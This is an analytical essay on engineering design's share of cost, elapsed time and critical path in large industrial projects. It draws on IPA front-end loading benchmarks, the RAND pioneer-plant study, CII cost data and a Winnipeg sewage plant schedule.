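# How much of a large industrial project's time and cost goes into engineering design

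## The phases of a large industrial project and three ways to measure the share of design

A large industrial project is a one-off job to design and build a plant that processes material in bulk, such as a refinery, a gas liquefaction plant, a copper mine's concentrator or a city's sewage works. These projects take years, and the bigger ones cost billions of dollars. The order of work is much the same whatever the product. Somebody makes a business case, engineers study the options and design the plant in increasing detail, buyers order the equipment, contractors build the plant, and operators start it up.

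Engineering design is the part of that work that produces documents: flow diagrams, layouts, calculations, equipment specifications and, eventually, the thousands of drawings that welders and concrete crews work from. There are at least three defensible answers to how much of a project it takes up, depending on whether we measure its share of the money, the calendar time or the chain of tasks that sets the finish date.

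### Up to the investment decision

The most important decision for the owner (the company or public body that pays for the plant and will run it) is the final investment decision, or FID, which commits the main capital. Everything from the first concept study up to FID is the front end. Westney and Dahl (2019), in *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning*, also divide the project at FID and call what follows project execution. They trace the oil and gas industry's interest in the front end to a 1986 report by the Construction Industry Institute, a US research body. The report introduced the influence curve, a chart on which the owner's power to affect the outcome is greatest at the start and declines from there. For example, an engineer can move a pump on a diagram in an afternoon, but moving it after its foundation has set requires a demolition crew and new pipe,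 and delays the project by weeks.

Many owners therefore go through the front end in stages, with a gate after each one where executives decide whether to pay for the next. This is usually called front-end loading (FEL). Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consulting firm that benchmarks capital projects, names three stages in *Front-End Loading (FEL) and the Stage-Gated Process* (2023): business planning (FEL 1), scope development (FEL 2) and project definition (FEL 3). IPA (2025) lists the aims as selecting the best project, identifying the right scope and preparing to execute it, which correspond to the three stages in order.

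Outside IPA the vocabulary is a mess. Newman, Begg and Welsh (2016), in *Front End Loading*, have "appraise", "select" and "define". A textbook chapter from TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, has front-end development phases 1 to 3. Gibson (2021), in *A Short Overview of Front End Planning*, lists pre-project planning, schematic design and sanctioning among the terms in use. (Different names need not mean the same boundaries, which matters whenever somebody compares how long "the front end" took on two projects.)

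FEL 1 settles the business case and involves little engineering. According to IPA's *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate*, the business unit almost always runs this phase, which examines what the opportunity is, how best to pursue it, whether the likely benefit justifies more work, and whether other projects would be a better use of the money. The gatekeepers receive a project charter, an economic model and a capital cost estimate that at some companies may still be wrong by 50% in either direction. Several versions of the plant are still under consideration.

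From then on, the company's projects organisation typically leads. In FEL 2 it chooses one version and develops it. *Mitigating Risks of Early Commitment in New Energy Projects*, an IPA article reprinted in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, divides the stage into FEL 2A, in which the team selects the scope, and FEL 2B, in which the team finishes developing it. Site investigation also normally starts in FEL 2. By the end of the stage, the team has an outline of a single plant, including its process, capacity and location.

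Design hours begin to accumulate in FEL 3. Its core is front-end engineering design (FEED), which fixes the main equipment, the layout and the cost estimate, while the team also plans the execution. Owners commonly hire an engineering contractor for this work. PwC's *FEED contracts and the consequences for bankability* (2023) describes FEED as taking the design to 30% before the owner tenders or awards the work. Executives then use the FEED package to decide at FID, and contractors use it to price the job. The TU Delft chapter advises owners to freeze the scope as far as possible by FID at the latest, while staying open to important news from the business side.

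The decision formally follows FEED, but JPT reports that on most industrial projects the owner has really committed by the end of FEL 2, and that executives reverse this commitment at FID only if something fundamental has changed. If that is right, FEED on a typical project is mostly preparation for spending the owner already intends, and a faster FEED would bring that spending forward. If owners were still deciding throughout FEED, finishing it sooner might only mean that the completed package waits longer for a decision.

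### From the investment decision to start-up

Execution runs from FID to the end of construction and consists of detailed engineering, procurement and construction. Owners often hire an EPC contractor to do all three under one contract. A city building a sewage works may prefer to hire a consultant for the design and then tender the construction separately.

Detailed engineering turns the FEED package into the drawings and specifications that buyers use to order equipment and crews use to build. Most of it happens after FID. Procurement is the buying stage. Long-lead equipment, such as compressors, reactors and transformers, complicates it because these items take a year or more to make and deliver.

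Design and purchasing each depend on information from the other. The designers specify a compressor, several makers bid, and the buyer picks one and places the order. The maker then supplies vendor data, meaning the machine's drawings, its weight and the position of its connections. Until that data arrives, the structural engineer cannot finish the foundation and the piping designer cannot finish the pipe, even if they have plenty of hours available.

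Construction crews build the plant from the drawings, equipment and bulk materials, and hand it over complete but never run. In commissioning, the contractor's people and the owner's operators flush the lines, test the instruments and safety systems, and bring in the first feed. After start-up, the plant passes to operations. Construction can start before all the drawings are finished, and on many process plants it overlaps with detailed engineering for months. The engineering lead is the part of the detailed engineering period that must pass before construction can start.

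### Cost, calendar and critical path

Share of cost, the simplest of the three measures, is the cost of design divided by the total installed cost (TIC), which is the full capital cost of the finished plant. Machines, materials and site labour make up most of the TIC. Designers work both before and after FID, so a figure for the front end alone, or for detailed engineering alone, covers only part of the design cost.

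Share of elapsed time is the number of months in which design is going on, divided by the number of months the whole project takes. It depends heavily on whether the count starts at the first concept study, at FID or at the signing of a contract, and published schedules use all three.

The third measure is design's share of the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the finish date. Shortening a task brings that date forward only if the task is on this chain. If the chain is shortened enough, another becomes the longest and sets the finish date instead. The months that design occupies on the critical path are therefore the most that faster design could save there, and the true saving may be smaller.

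The three measures can give very different results for the same project. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and takes five years, and that 100 engineers spend one of those years on its detailed design, at a full cost of $200,000 each. Detailed design then accounts for $20 million, or 2% of the cost, and 20% of the calendar time. Suppose also that the buyer ordered a compressor on the first day of that year, from a specification already in the FEED package, that it takes 18 months to arrive, and that the plant's finish date depends on when it arrives. As long as the drawings are ready before the compressor is, detailed design takes up none of the critical path. The share of cost helps an owner estimate what cheaper engineers would save, but only the share of the critical path shows whether faster design would get the plant running sooner.

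### What else happens during a design phase

Even design time on the critical path includes more than design labour (the hours worked by engineers and drafters). A bar marked "design" on a schedule usually also covers surveys, laboratory tests, bids, permits, management reviews and the wait for vendor data.

Site investigation is one example. JPT says a project team has to find out about the soils and hydrology, access, permitting and local regulatory regime at each site, and it singles out site issues as something that could kill a project because no company can standardise them. Someone has to drill the holes and send the samples away. Bidding is another example. The same article advises companies to use the "downtime" after they submit a bid to do more definition work, which implies that time passes at that stage whether or not the engineers are busy. Westney and Dahl criticise many schedulers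 for leaving out the links between engineering and the commercial side of a project, such as deals with feedstock suppliers and customers, or loans that depend on export credit agencies. Those negotiations often affect the schedule too.

Westney and Dahl also object more generally to the belief that if the engineering and planning are complete enough, the promised cost and start-up date will hold. They call this the "FEL Fallacy", because documents can be complete and still be wrong. Their example is a scheduler who assumes that visas and work permits for thousands of labourers on a refinery in a developing country will take as long as they did on the last job, an industrial park in Europe. Finishing the drawings in half the time would not correct that schedule. Westney and Dahl run a consultancy that sells independent risk assessments, so they have a commercial interest in this argument,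 but the distinction between complete and correct documents seems sound. Faster design could still improve correctness if teams spent the time they gained on checking their assumptions, though it is uncertain whether they would.

Owners can already shorten the front end by leaving out some of the work. JPT describes fast-track projects that skip definition work and merge gates in the hope of starting execution sooner, and rates them as much riskier than projects that finish the front end first. This is evidence about omitting work, but it gives little indication of what would happen if a team did all the same work in a fraction of the time.

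### A worked schedule: Winnipeg's South End plant

Planners of the expansion of the South End Sewage Treatment Plant in Winnipeg, Canada, laid out several options for its schedule. One of them takes 54 months:

| Stage | Months | Length | Share of the 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary and detailed design | 1–14 | 14 months | 26% |
| Tender to submittals | 15–21 | 7 months | 13% |
| Equipment, civil works, erection and commissioning | 22–54 | 33 months | 61% |

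(Submittals are the drawings and data that contractors and equipment makers send back for the designers to check, so they include vendor data.)

This schedule is unusually easy to read because its phases don't overlap. Design ends before the tender opens, and construction comes after both. Every month of design therefore delays the finish by a month, so design's share of elapsed time and its share of the critical path are both 26%. The two shares would differ on a plant where construction began before design was finished.

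Another option takes 66 months, with the same 14 months of design at the start. Design's share falls to 21% because the rest of the project takes a year longer. Since the percentage depends on the length of construction as well as design, it is safer to compare projects in months first.

The share of design also depends on which tasks the design phase includes. In an earlier plan for upgrading the same plant, the engineering consultant Stantec allowed about three years for construction and one year for everything before it. That one year had to cover functional design, detailed design, tendering and the award of the contract, and Stantec called the design schedule very aggressive. The year is a quarter of the total, close to the 26% for the 54-month option, but the 26% represents 14 months of design alone. Adding the period from tender to submittals brings the time before equipment and civil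 works to 21 months, or 39%. Stantec's four years also leave out earlier studies, including the report that contains the plan.

These are all plans, and the plant did not follow the early one. Stantec's plan put the plant in commissioning by early 2012, ahead of a licence deadline at the end of that year. According to CTV News' *Sewer project in Winnipeg needs $10 million more to finish* (2025), the expansion was "almost done" in April 2025, with its contractor due to leave on 2 May and a list of deficiencies still open. Such delay is usually measured as slip, the extra time an activity takes as a percentage of its planned time, so a ten-month task that takes thirteen months has slipped 30%. The share of design in the finished project will be lower than planned if construction slips more than design, and higher if design slips more.

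If the 54-month option is accurate, removing the whole design bar would leave a 40-month project. But the whole bar probably couldn't be removed, because part of those 14 months is presumably soil tests, city reviews and time with the regulator, which faster drafting wouldn't shorten. Engineers also check submittals, so faster engineers might save a few weeks of the seven months after the design is finished. Refineries, gas plants and copper mines have the same mixture of work and waiting, on a larger scale and with more of it running in parallel. For them too, the question is which months would disappear if the engineers' work took no time.

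## Independent Project Analysis: what its benchmarks say about the front end

The Winnipeg schedule is a plan for a single plant. To find out what the front end usually costs and how long it takes, we would need records from many finished projects, which companies mostly keep private. IPA collects cost, schedule and design data from owners, keeps the data in a private database, and tells each client how its projects compare with other companies'.

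### From pioneer plants to a benchmarking firm

The approach goes back to the RAND Corporation, a US research institute where Edward Merrow worked before founding IPA. In the late 1970s the US government was interested in plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and shale, but their estimated cost kept rising, and the Department of Energy paid RAND to find out why. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 North American plants, most of which used some new technology. Under nondisclosure agreements, 34 oil, chemical, mineral and engineering firms supplied over 400 items of data per plant.

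They compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with what the plants eventually cost, after adjusting for inflation, changes of capacity, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the true cost. Estimates made at the end of project definition, when the firm had settled the plant's scope and basic layout, averaged 78%, and those made when engineering was nearly complete averaged 93%. Inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which are often blamed for overruns, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

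One main cause was how little the estimators knew about the project. Merrow and colleagues measured this with an index that ran from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (not defined at all). Half of the index was the state of the engineering, rated on a four-point scale, and half was the average quality of information on four site matters: the arrangement of units on and off the site, soils and hydrology, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. Each extra point lowered the estimate by about 4% of the final cost, or about 6% if the process was still in research and development. For a proven process, moving from a fully defined project to one with no engineering or site information would therefore lower the estimate by about 24% of the final cost.

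This finding was about the accuracy of estimates. An owner who had investigated the soil was less likely to be badly surprised, but the plant was not necessarily cheaper or faster to build.

Merrow moved to IPA in the late 1980s and took the method with him. *Front-End Loading in the Oil and Gas Industry* (van der Weijde, 2008), a master's thesis written at Delft and Shell, reports that IPA's database had passed 10,000 projects by 2008 and that ExxonMobil was presenting its cost performance against the industry in its annual review. IPA now scores projects at the gates and again after closeout, and large owners compare results through its Industry Benchmarking Consortium.

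### The FEL Index

IPA's main measure of front-end work is the FEL Index, which rates how well a team has defined its project at a given moment, most importantly at FID. Its three components are site factors, engineering status and project execution planning (Aditya Munshi of IPA, *The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects*, in the same June 2025 newsletter as Marton, 2025). The RAND index already included site information and the state of the engineering, but not execution planning, which covers how the team will build the project.

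A lower score means better definition. Van der Weijde puts the "best practical" range at 4 to 5 and rates anything above 5.75 as fair or worse. IPA's ratings, from best to worst, are Best Practical, Good, Fair, Poor and Inadequate. The target is enough definition to go ahead safely, which is well short of a finished design. For an oil or gas field, Newman and colleagues list other components of the score, including the reservoir's complexity and how well the company has appraised it, so part of the score depends on geologists and drilling engineers.

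Few projects reach the target. Marton looked at site and sustaining projects, which are the jobs that keep an existing plant running or improve it, and found that only 13% of those in the last five years started execution with a Good or Best Practical rating. Another 58% were Poor or Inadequate. In the consortium's 2025 sample, which Munshi describes as coming from some of the strongest project organisations in industry, 16% were Best Practical. (Shell did far better in van der Weijde's sample of 44 projects, of which about two-thirds scored between 4 and 5.)

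Munshi reports that execution planning is the weakest of the three components. A project can therefore score badly even when its flow diagrams are in good order, if nobody has worked out how the construction crews will get access or who will manage them. Cheaper design labour would do little to help that project directly, though it might free some people to do the planning.

### What the front end costs

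According to Merrow (2011), in *Industrial Megaprojects*, thoroughly defining and planning a very large project usually takes 3 to 5% of its eventual capital cost. Merrow counts a project as a megaproject if it costs more than about $1.7 billion in 2010 dollars. At that threshold, the front end costs $51 million to $85 million, all of it spent before the owner formally commits to building. If the owner then cancels, the money counts as an expense and reduces that year's earnings.

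Merrow thinks that owners should know the eventual cost with fair confidence after spending only about 1% of it, and that a company unwilling to risk that much should stay out of the business. But many owners skimp on front-end work, and megaprojects often reach authorisation less well defined than smaller projects. Merrow gives two main reasons for skimping, time and money. Nearly free engineering would weaken the second by putting less money at risk.

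Smaller projects spend a larger share of TIC on definition. According to Marton, the site projects that reached a Good or Best Practical rating spent 8 to 9%. Worse-defined projects spent less, and Marton associates spending three percentage points more on the front end with savings of about 15% in overall cost. On a $200 million portfolio, that would be $6 million more spent on definition and $30 million saved. A saving that large is a reason to ask whether the extra work caused it.

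Van der Weijde's thesis on Shell gives a wider range of 1 to 7%. The range comes from a 2003 publication by De Groen and colleagues on the Dutch process industry, not from Shell data. It is useful mainly as a sign that the percentage varies widely.

Small projects need a bigger share, probably because much of the work doesn't shrink with the plant. A new pump station and a new refinery both need a written scope, an estimate, a schedule, a safety check and a gate review. If the bare minimum cost $300,000, it would be 3% of a $10 million project and 0.03% of a $1 billion one.

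Company procedures reinforce this. The best-performing sites in Marton's study used one work process for projects of every size, on the theory that each step should be easier on a small project but should still be done. Van der Weijde found that Shell also required nearly the same activities whatever the project's size, although a project under €10 million might replace a workshop with a short meeting.

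Some of this effort may be wasted. Kraus (2012), in *Small project execution*, a Delft thesis about Shell's Pernis refinery, suggests that small projects may suffer from "over-processing" when companies manage them like big ones. Marton answers that if a simpler process exists, people find excuses to use it on projects too complex for it. Both could be right, in which case part of the 8 to 9% goes toward preventing misuse of a simpler process rather than improving the design.

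All these percentages stop at FID, and they include work that isn't design at all, such as cost estimating and execution planning.

### How long the front end takes

IPA publishes much less about time. Its 2025 newsletters report durations as percentage changes and deviations from plan, and it keeps the underlying figures in months in its private database. The one hint in Merrow's book is that a big change of scope shortly before authorisation would take another year or two to work through before the project was ready again. That is the time to redo part of the front end on a megaproject, so the whole front end presumably takes longer.

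For actual months we have to go back to the RAND report, which gives averages for its sample of plants:

| Stage | Average length, months | Range, months |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

These stages don't exactly match today's. In the RAND scheme, the firm approved full engineering design at the end of project definition, then made a budget estimate once that design was at least 30% complete. This was often the last estimate that management formally considered. A modern FEED package also takes the design to about 30%, so today's front end corresponds to the 14 months of definition plus the early part of engineering. Engineering doesn't progress quite evenly, but if it did, the first 30% of its 20 months would take six months, making the front end about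 20 months long.

The stages also overlap. Merrow and colleagues say that construction usually began when the design was less than half complete, though on pioneer plants it sometimes waited until the design was nearly finished. If construction began ten months into engineering, it would start 24 months after definition began, and the plant would be running after 55 months, so 44% of the total time would come before construction. If construction waited for the whole design, the figures would be 34 months out of 65, or 52%.

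Those are large shares, but companies used part of this time to examine sites, obtain approvals and, in some cases, go back to the laboratory. The plants, now around half a century old, were also unusually innovative, so a repeat of a familiar unit should need less definition. Some of the companies skipped the stage.

In *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve*, IPA's chief executive, Mishra (2025), reports that the time from the start of FEL 2 to FID has grown by 15% since the pandemic for projects of the same complexity. If this phase typically took 20 months before, it now takes 23. Comparing projects of equal complexity matters because the increase could otherwise just reflect owners taking on harder projects.

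After FID, engineering on onshore industrial projects takes about 50% longer than planned on average, according to Mishra. Yet a routine onshore project finishes only three to six months late. If its plan allowed 20 months for engineering, the average in the RAND sample, a 50% overrun would be ten months. Much of that delay would then not affect the finish date, presumably because construction overlaps with design or because the plan had some slack.

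The absorbed months can still cause harm. Mishra says late engineering has major effects in the field when the drawings also arrive out of sequence. A crew can't do much with piping drawings that arrive before the steel drawings. A 50% slip could mean that the engineers have become slow, that the planners were unrealistic, or both.

Execution as a whole has also slowed. Munshi reports that large projects have lost about 20% of their execution speed over two decades, while average schedule slip has roughly doubled to about 18%. Those numbers include procurement and construction, so they don't show how much of the loss is due to engineering.

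### Too few experienced people

IPA attributes the slow front end mainly to staffing. According to Mishra, the root cause is that owners have too few people, with too little experience and the wrong skills. IPA spoke to 25 industrial companies in 2024, and two-thirds considered themselves understaffed. Many have plenty of people near retirement and plenty of recent recruits, but hardly anyone in between to train the recruits. The pandemic made this worse, and then the number of projects rose sharply again.

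Contractors have the same problem, partly because owners hire their people away. IPA regularly surveys more than 35 companies about the contractor market, and respondents attributed engineering delays mainly to contractors' lack of available staff and the inexperience of the staff they had. Mishra recommends that owners put more engineers onto projects to monitor the design and check its quality.

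This is the best evidence from IPA that design labour limits speed. Owners and contractors keep naming the shortage of engineers as the cause of delay, which we wouldn't expect if engineering hours were abundant. The pandemic doesn't fully explain the shortage. In 2008, reviewers at Shell told van der Weijde that a staff shortage often left nobody to check the cost estimates.

If the shortage accounted for the entire 15% increase, ending it would take the 23-month project back to 20 months, a cut of 13%. Nearly free labour could in principle save more than that, because team sizes were limited even before the pandemic. But the shortage probably explains only part of the increase. Mishra also describes fewer bidders, long negotiations over contract terms, and bids so high that owners discover at FID that they can't afford the project, all of which can delay a decision after the engineers have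 finished. Longer equipment deliveries have put pressure on schedules too.

IPA postponed about 30% of its planned readiness interviews in 2024, some by a few weeks and some indefinitely. In some cases the team wasn't ready or FEED work was taking longer than expected. In others, the estimate was higher than the team had hoped or the project no longer made economic sense.

*Portfolio Level Analysis of Site-Based Development Phase Delays*, an IPA study of 20 site projects at one client company, supports the same conclusion. The client's front-end phases kept running late, even though it was following its own process and its execution schedules were of good quality on average. The delays came mainly from poor planning, procurement and contracting problems such as limits on placing orders, slow allocation of people (especially after somebody left), and late approvals. Faster engineers would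 have helped with the staffing problem but not with the late approvals.

Which roles are unfilled also matters. Munshi counts a project as resource-limited if it lacks a key function, relies mostly on contractors, or has an inexperienced project manager and engineering lead. Only 45% of the projects in the 2025 sample had an owner's construction manager in place at authorisation. When resource-limited teams lost key members, their cost growth rose by 24% and their schedule slip by more than 16%. Adequately staffed teams with similar turnover had cost growth of about 8% and no extra slip.

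So both engineering hours and experienced judgment are scarce. An owner could buy plenty of cheap drawings and still have to wait for someone who can tell whether they are right. If automation supplied only the drawings, experienced reviewers might become more of a bottleneck because they would have more packages to check. The gain would be much larger if automation could also check the drawings competently. IPA's data don't separate the time spent producing drawings from the time spent checking them.

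### Do better scores cause better projects?

Owners pay for front-end work because they believe it makes the rest of the project go better, and IPA's evidence supports them. Marton drew on more than 4,500 projects and found that, over the last five years, those with Good or Best Practical definition were 15% more cost effective than those with Poor definition. Only the well-defined projects had a positive return on investment. This goes further than the old RAND result because cost effectiveness measures a project's cost against the industry's, not just against its own estimate.

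Van der Weijde found some support at Shell, where the FEL Index was one of three front-end measures that correlated significantly with at least two of the five measures of success, which covered cost, schedule and overall performance. The other two were IPA's rating of the project team and whether major design changes came late. Some front-end practices helped on one measure of success but had no effect, or a harmful one, on another. *Front End Loading as an Integral Part of the Project Execution Model*, a paper on shipbuilding, describes the thesis as drawing on 458 Shell projects, but van der Weijde had index scores at FID for only 44.

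All of this is correlation. A company with capable people tends to both define and build its projects well, and an easy project is easier to define and to finish. An impatient owner may both rush the front end and demand an impossible completion date, which the project would miss even with a perfect design package. Merrow, who blames schedule pressure for more megaproject failures than anything else, describes a group of deepwater oil developments that a company tried to deliver in 70% of the usual time for 70% of the usual cost, with an inexperienced contractor. They overran by billions of dollars, and the most important one was four years late. It is hard to say how much of that was due to poor definition.

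A set of low-carbon projects had the same difficulty. Paul Barshop of IPA, writing in the same newsletter as Mishra, compares 12 completed projects, such as biofuel and carbon capture plants, with 436 others of similar technical complexity from the same years. The low-carbon group had Poor definition at FID and planned to finish 14% faster than average, largely to meet the conditions of government subsidies. Its costs grew by 31% and its schedules slipped by 46%. The comparison group had Fair definition, no cost growth and a 25% schedule slip.

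Barshop illustrates this with an average execution time of 30 months. The low-carbon project plans for 26 months and takes about 38, a year longer than promised. But a comparison project that planned for 30 months and slipped by 25% would also take about 38. On these averages the rushed projects finished no later than the others! They were dreadful at keeping promises and much worse on cost, but the example gives no reason to think that better definition would have delivered the plants sooner. (Averages can mislead here, and 12 projects is a small sample.)

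Barshop gives a plausible explanation of how poor definition could cause trouble. On the typical failed project, the team discovered as the design progressed that it had underestimated the scope, and the extra engineering and purchasing then delayed construction and made the crews less productive. It seems very likely that poor definition is a cause of trouble and not just a symptom. The size of the effect is much less certain, and I would not put much weight on the figure of five dollars saved for every dollar spent.

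Newman and colleagues interviewed 34 senior staff at six oil and gas companies. Over 80% called front-end loading very important, but none treated the benchmark score as a hard condition for passing a gate. Interviewees complained that the consultants didn't know the project in depth, that teams could influence them, and that the model was too rigid and worked best for familiar kinds of project. Some weren't convinced that better front-end loading led to an earlier start-up, the claim that matters most for project length.

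Newman and colleagues favor the score over expert judgment. They cite about 200 studies, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, that compared statistical formulas with expert judgment in fields from cancer survival to wine prices. The formulas were clearly better in about 60% of them, and most of the rest were ties. Experts are most reliable when they see similar cases often and learn quickly how their judgments turned out, whereas project executives see a series of unusual projects and wait years for the result. This is a good argument for taking a bad score seriously as a forecast. It doesn't resolve the doubt about start-up dates, because a score can predict delay even if the missing paperwork doesn't cause it, in which case completing the paperwork wouldn't prevent the delay.

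Westney and Dahl raise a different objection. They ask why, if front-end loading works, the oil and gas industry has become no better at predicting its projects after investing so heavily in it. They also think the process can take too much time and money, and that it lets people hide behind procedure. IPA could reply that owners follow the procedure without defining their projects well. Marton finds that definition on site projects has got worse over the last five years, so worse results are to be expected. This reply is weaker for large projects, because Munshi says their average rating has stayed in the Fair range for more than a decade. Such a steady rating can't explain much of a decline in performance unless most of the decline happened earlier. Munshi also blames weaker teams and project controls, which may well be right, but in that case poor definition is only one of the causes.

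Finally, IPA sells benchmarks, and Marton's article recommends that owners measure their front-end work with an assessment tool, giving IPA's as an example and mentioning that a new one is coming. Because the database is private, outsiders can't rerun the analysis with different assumptions. Van der Weijde wrote in 2008 that no scientific work had yet justified the claim that front-end loading more than pays for itself. A later paper by Delft researchers, *The influence of project front-end management and project complexity on project success*, still describes the empirical basis as thin.

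On the other hand, IPA's clients supply the data and know how their own projects turned out, so they could notice if the scores were useless. The RAND study also reached its conclusion about definition and accuracy before there was a firm to profit from it, and it published its equations. That result is the most reliable part of the case. The claims that good definition saves 15% of the cost or brings the start-up date forward depend much more on trusting IPA.

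## The Construction Industry Institute: what share of cost is engineering

IPA's cost shares cover only the work before FID, and most of the design work comes after it. The most useful public source for the total cost of engineering is the Construction Industry Institute (CII), the research body at the University of Texas at Austin that published the 1986 report on the front end. Its members include owners such as ExxonMobil and Dow and contractors such as Bechtel and Fluor. CII gives some university researchers access to members' project data, so people outside the member companies have been able to test some of its claims.

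### What members report

CII has benchmarked its members' projects since 1995. Choi, Yun and colleagues, in *Cost Normalization Procedure for Phase-Based Performance Measurement*, put the database at more than 2,820 projects by 2014, with a combined cost of over $424 billion. That is an average of about $150 million each. Members report budgets, actual costs, and planned and actual dates, and they can break these down into five phases. The University of Texas at Austin's *10-10 Glossary* defines the phases as follows:

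| Phase | Starts with | Ends with | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end planning | A business need | Authorisation of the full budget | Owner's team, consultants, environmental permits, technology licences |
| Engineering | Contract with the engineering firm | Release of the last approved drawings | Designers' fees, owner's and other project managers |
| Procurement | Plan for buying the engineered equipment | Delivery of all of it to the site | Equipment, transport, buyers, factory inspections |
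| Construction | First foundations or piles | Completion of the plant, before it runs | Site labour, bulk materials, construction equipment |
| Start-up | Completion of the plant | Handover in steady operation | Operator training, wasted feedstock, suppliers' fees |

These definitions put FEED in front-end planning, so the cost of CII's engineering phase is roughly the cost of detailed engineering. It also includes the cost of some people who don't design anything, such as the owner's project managers. The phases overlap, so their durations can add up to more than the project's.

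CII's total project cost excludes land, site clearing, demolition, underground piping and most spare parts. If those items made up 10% of the owner's total cost, engineering that was 15% of CII's total would be 13.5% of the owner's total.

Most of the projects are small. For a master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Investigating the Effect of Front-End Planning in Fast-Track Delivery Systems*, Sindhu (2016) used a version of the database with projects ranging from a $34,201 renovation to one costing $8.7 billion. The Construction Owners Association of Alberta (COAA) shares CII's system and definitions, and its *Alberta Report III* (2019) compares Albertan projects with US ones. Of the US projects, 62% cost less than $50 million and only 1% cost more than $1 billion. In Alberta, where companies build large oil sands plants, 12% cost more than $1 billion. The database includes projects on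 several continents, but the published comparisons mostly cover those in the US and Alberta.

CII members also submit their data voluntarily. CII's *Benchmarking Associates Guide* tells them not to submit only their best projects, and to leave out any with incomplete or unreliable data. Leaving these out is sensible, but badly run projects probably also have bad records, so the database may make the industry look better than it is. The US projects in COAA's comparison finished on average 1% over budget and 5% late. IPA reports an average slip of about 18% on large projects, though some of that gap must be due to project size.

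Many bad forecasts can also occur even when the average error is near zero, because overruns and underruns cancel out. The trade magazine ENR reports that only 5.4% of the 975 industrial projects CII analysed met its "best in class" standard for predictable cost and schedule.

### Could engineering cost only 2%?

In the 1990s, a CII research team studied whether owners could cut engineering to 2% of total installed cost (TIC). According to CII's *A Framework and Practices for Cost-Effective Engineering* (1998), engineering had typically cost 5 to 10% of TIC on projects made mostly of standard equipment, and 15 to 20% on custom-designed process plants. The team concluded that 2% was achievable for the standard projects but not for the custom plants, though some reduction might be possible there.

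The likely reason for the difference is that the manufacturer has already designed the standard equipment, such as a packaging line or a small boiler, for earlier sales. The buyer's engineers still have to write a specification, find room for the machine and connect it to power and water. On a custom process plant, they have to work out the flows, temperatures and pressures for the particular feedstock and product, then size the vessels, pipes and controls to suit. If the feedstock changes, they may have to redo much of this work.

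CII's keywords for the study include "Use of Minimum Specs", "Bare Essential Requirements" and "Nucor Way", the last presumably after the US steelmaker. They suggest an owner who tells the supplier what the machine must do and lets the supplier decide the rest. Many large owners instead have long in-house standards for things such as paint, valves and wiring. An engineer has to apply each standard to the machine, even though the machine would probably work without them.

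Part of the drop to 2% would be an accounting effect, because the price of a standard machine includes some of its maker's design costs, which the owner records under procurement. The owner still saves money because the maker spreads the cost of one design over many customers, but the 2% understates how much engineering went into the plant.

In *Systematic Engineering Drives EPC Project Success*, consulting engineer Syamal Poddar splits the TIC of a typical plant into 10 to 20% for engineering, 35 to 45% for procurement and 40 to 50% for construction. These are rules of thumb with no dataset behind them, but they are broadly consistent with CII's split. The low end of Poddar's engineering range, 10%, is the top of CII's range for standard equipment, and the high end, 20%, is the top of CII's range for custom plants.

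Poddar also estimates that front-end work accounts for 15 to 25% of the total engineering effort. Multiplying this range by engineering's share of TIC gives 1.5 to 5% of TIC, which fits reasonably well with Merrow's 3 to 5% for the whole front end of a megaproject. On these figures, at least three-quarters of the engineering happens after the front end.

Construction takes a larger share in the CII data than in Poddar's split. COAA puts it at 53% of total cost on US projects and 62% in Alberta. The difference from Poddar's split is probably due to definitions, because CII counts bulk materials such as pipe and cable as construction, while Poddar may well count them as procurement. If construction takes 53% and engineering 15 to 20%, 27 to 32% remains for equipment, front-end planning and start-up.

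COAA's data don't show that design has become less laborious since the 1998 ranges, even though engineers now have much better software. Its Albertan projects needed 0.68 engineering hours per foot of pipe in the first group, which it collected up to 2009, and 1.12 hours, or 64% more, in the group from 2015 to 2019. Each group had 19 projects. The later projects may simply have had more complicated piping.

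### The engineering bill for a $2 billion plant

Suppose an owner builds a custom process plant for $2 billion, engineering costs $100 an hour (including salary, overheads and the contractor's profit), and an engineer works 2,000 hours a year. Each staff-year then costs $200,000. The table also shows the shares for a plant of standard equipment, and the effect of a $150 hourly rate.

| Engineering share of TIC | Cost | Hours at $100 | Staff-years at $100 | Staff-years at $150 |
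|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | 1 million | 500 | 333 |
| 10% | $200 million | 2 million | 1,000 | 667 |
| 15% | $300 million | 3 million | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 20% | $400 million | 4 million | 2,000 | 1,333 |

The custom plant therefore needs 3 to 4 million hours at the lower rate, or 1,500 to 2,000 staff-years. Piping takes many of those hours. COAA's US averages are 0.8 hours per foot of pipe and 124 hours per piece of equipment, so 100,000 feet of pipe takes 80,000 hours to design, as much as about 645 pieces of equipment. Design takes far fewer hours than construction. On the US projects, for example, a ton of structural steel took 6 hours to engineer and 37 to erect.

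If design labour were free, the owner could save at most $300 million to $400 million on this plant's own engineering, which is the whole engineering bill, and would still have to pay $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion for everything else. The actual saving would be smaller, because the bill includes project managers and other costs that aren't design labour. If those came to a fifth of the bill, the saving would be $240 million to $320 million. Equipment makers employ designers too, and if their labour also became free, competition might bring down the price of compressors and vessels, so the owner would also save on procurement.

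The owner spends only a small part of this money before the final investment decision (FID), while the project could still be cancelled. Poddar estimates that front-end work is 15 to 25% of the engineering, which would be $45 million to $100 million.

The $300 million saving also depends on the drawings being as good as before. At the US average of 53%, construction of this plant costs $1.06 billion. If mistakes in the free drawings raised that by 28%, the saving would be gone. Construction overruns can come close to that size. They averaged 22% of the estimate in COAA's Albertan sample, though only 4% in the US.

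This arithmetic does not give a duration. An owner could spread 1,500 staff-years over 750 people for two years or 500 for three, but either team would need the vendor data before it could finish.

### Does more planning pay?

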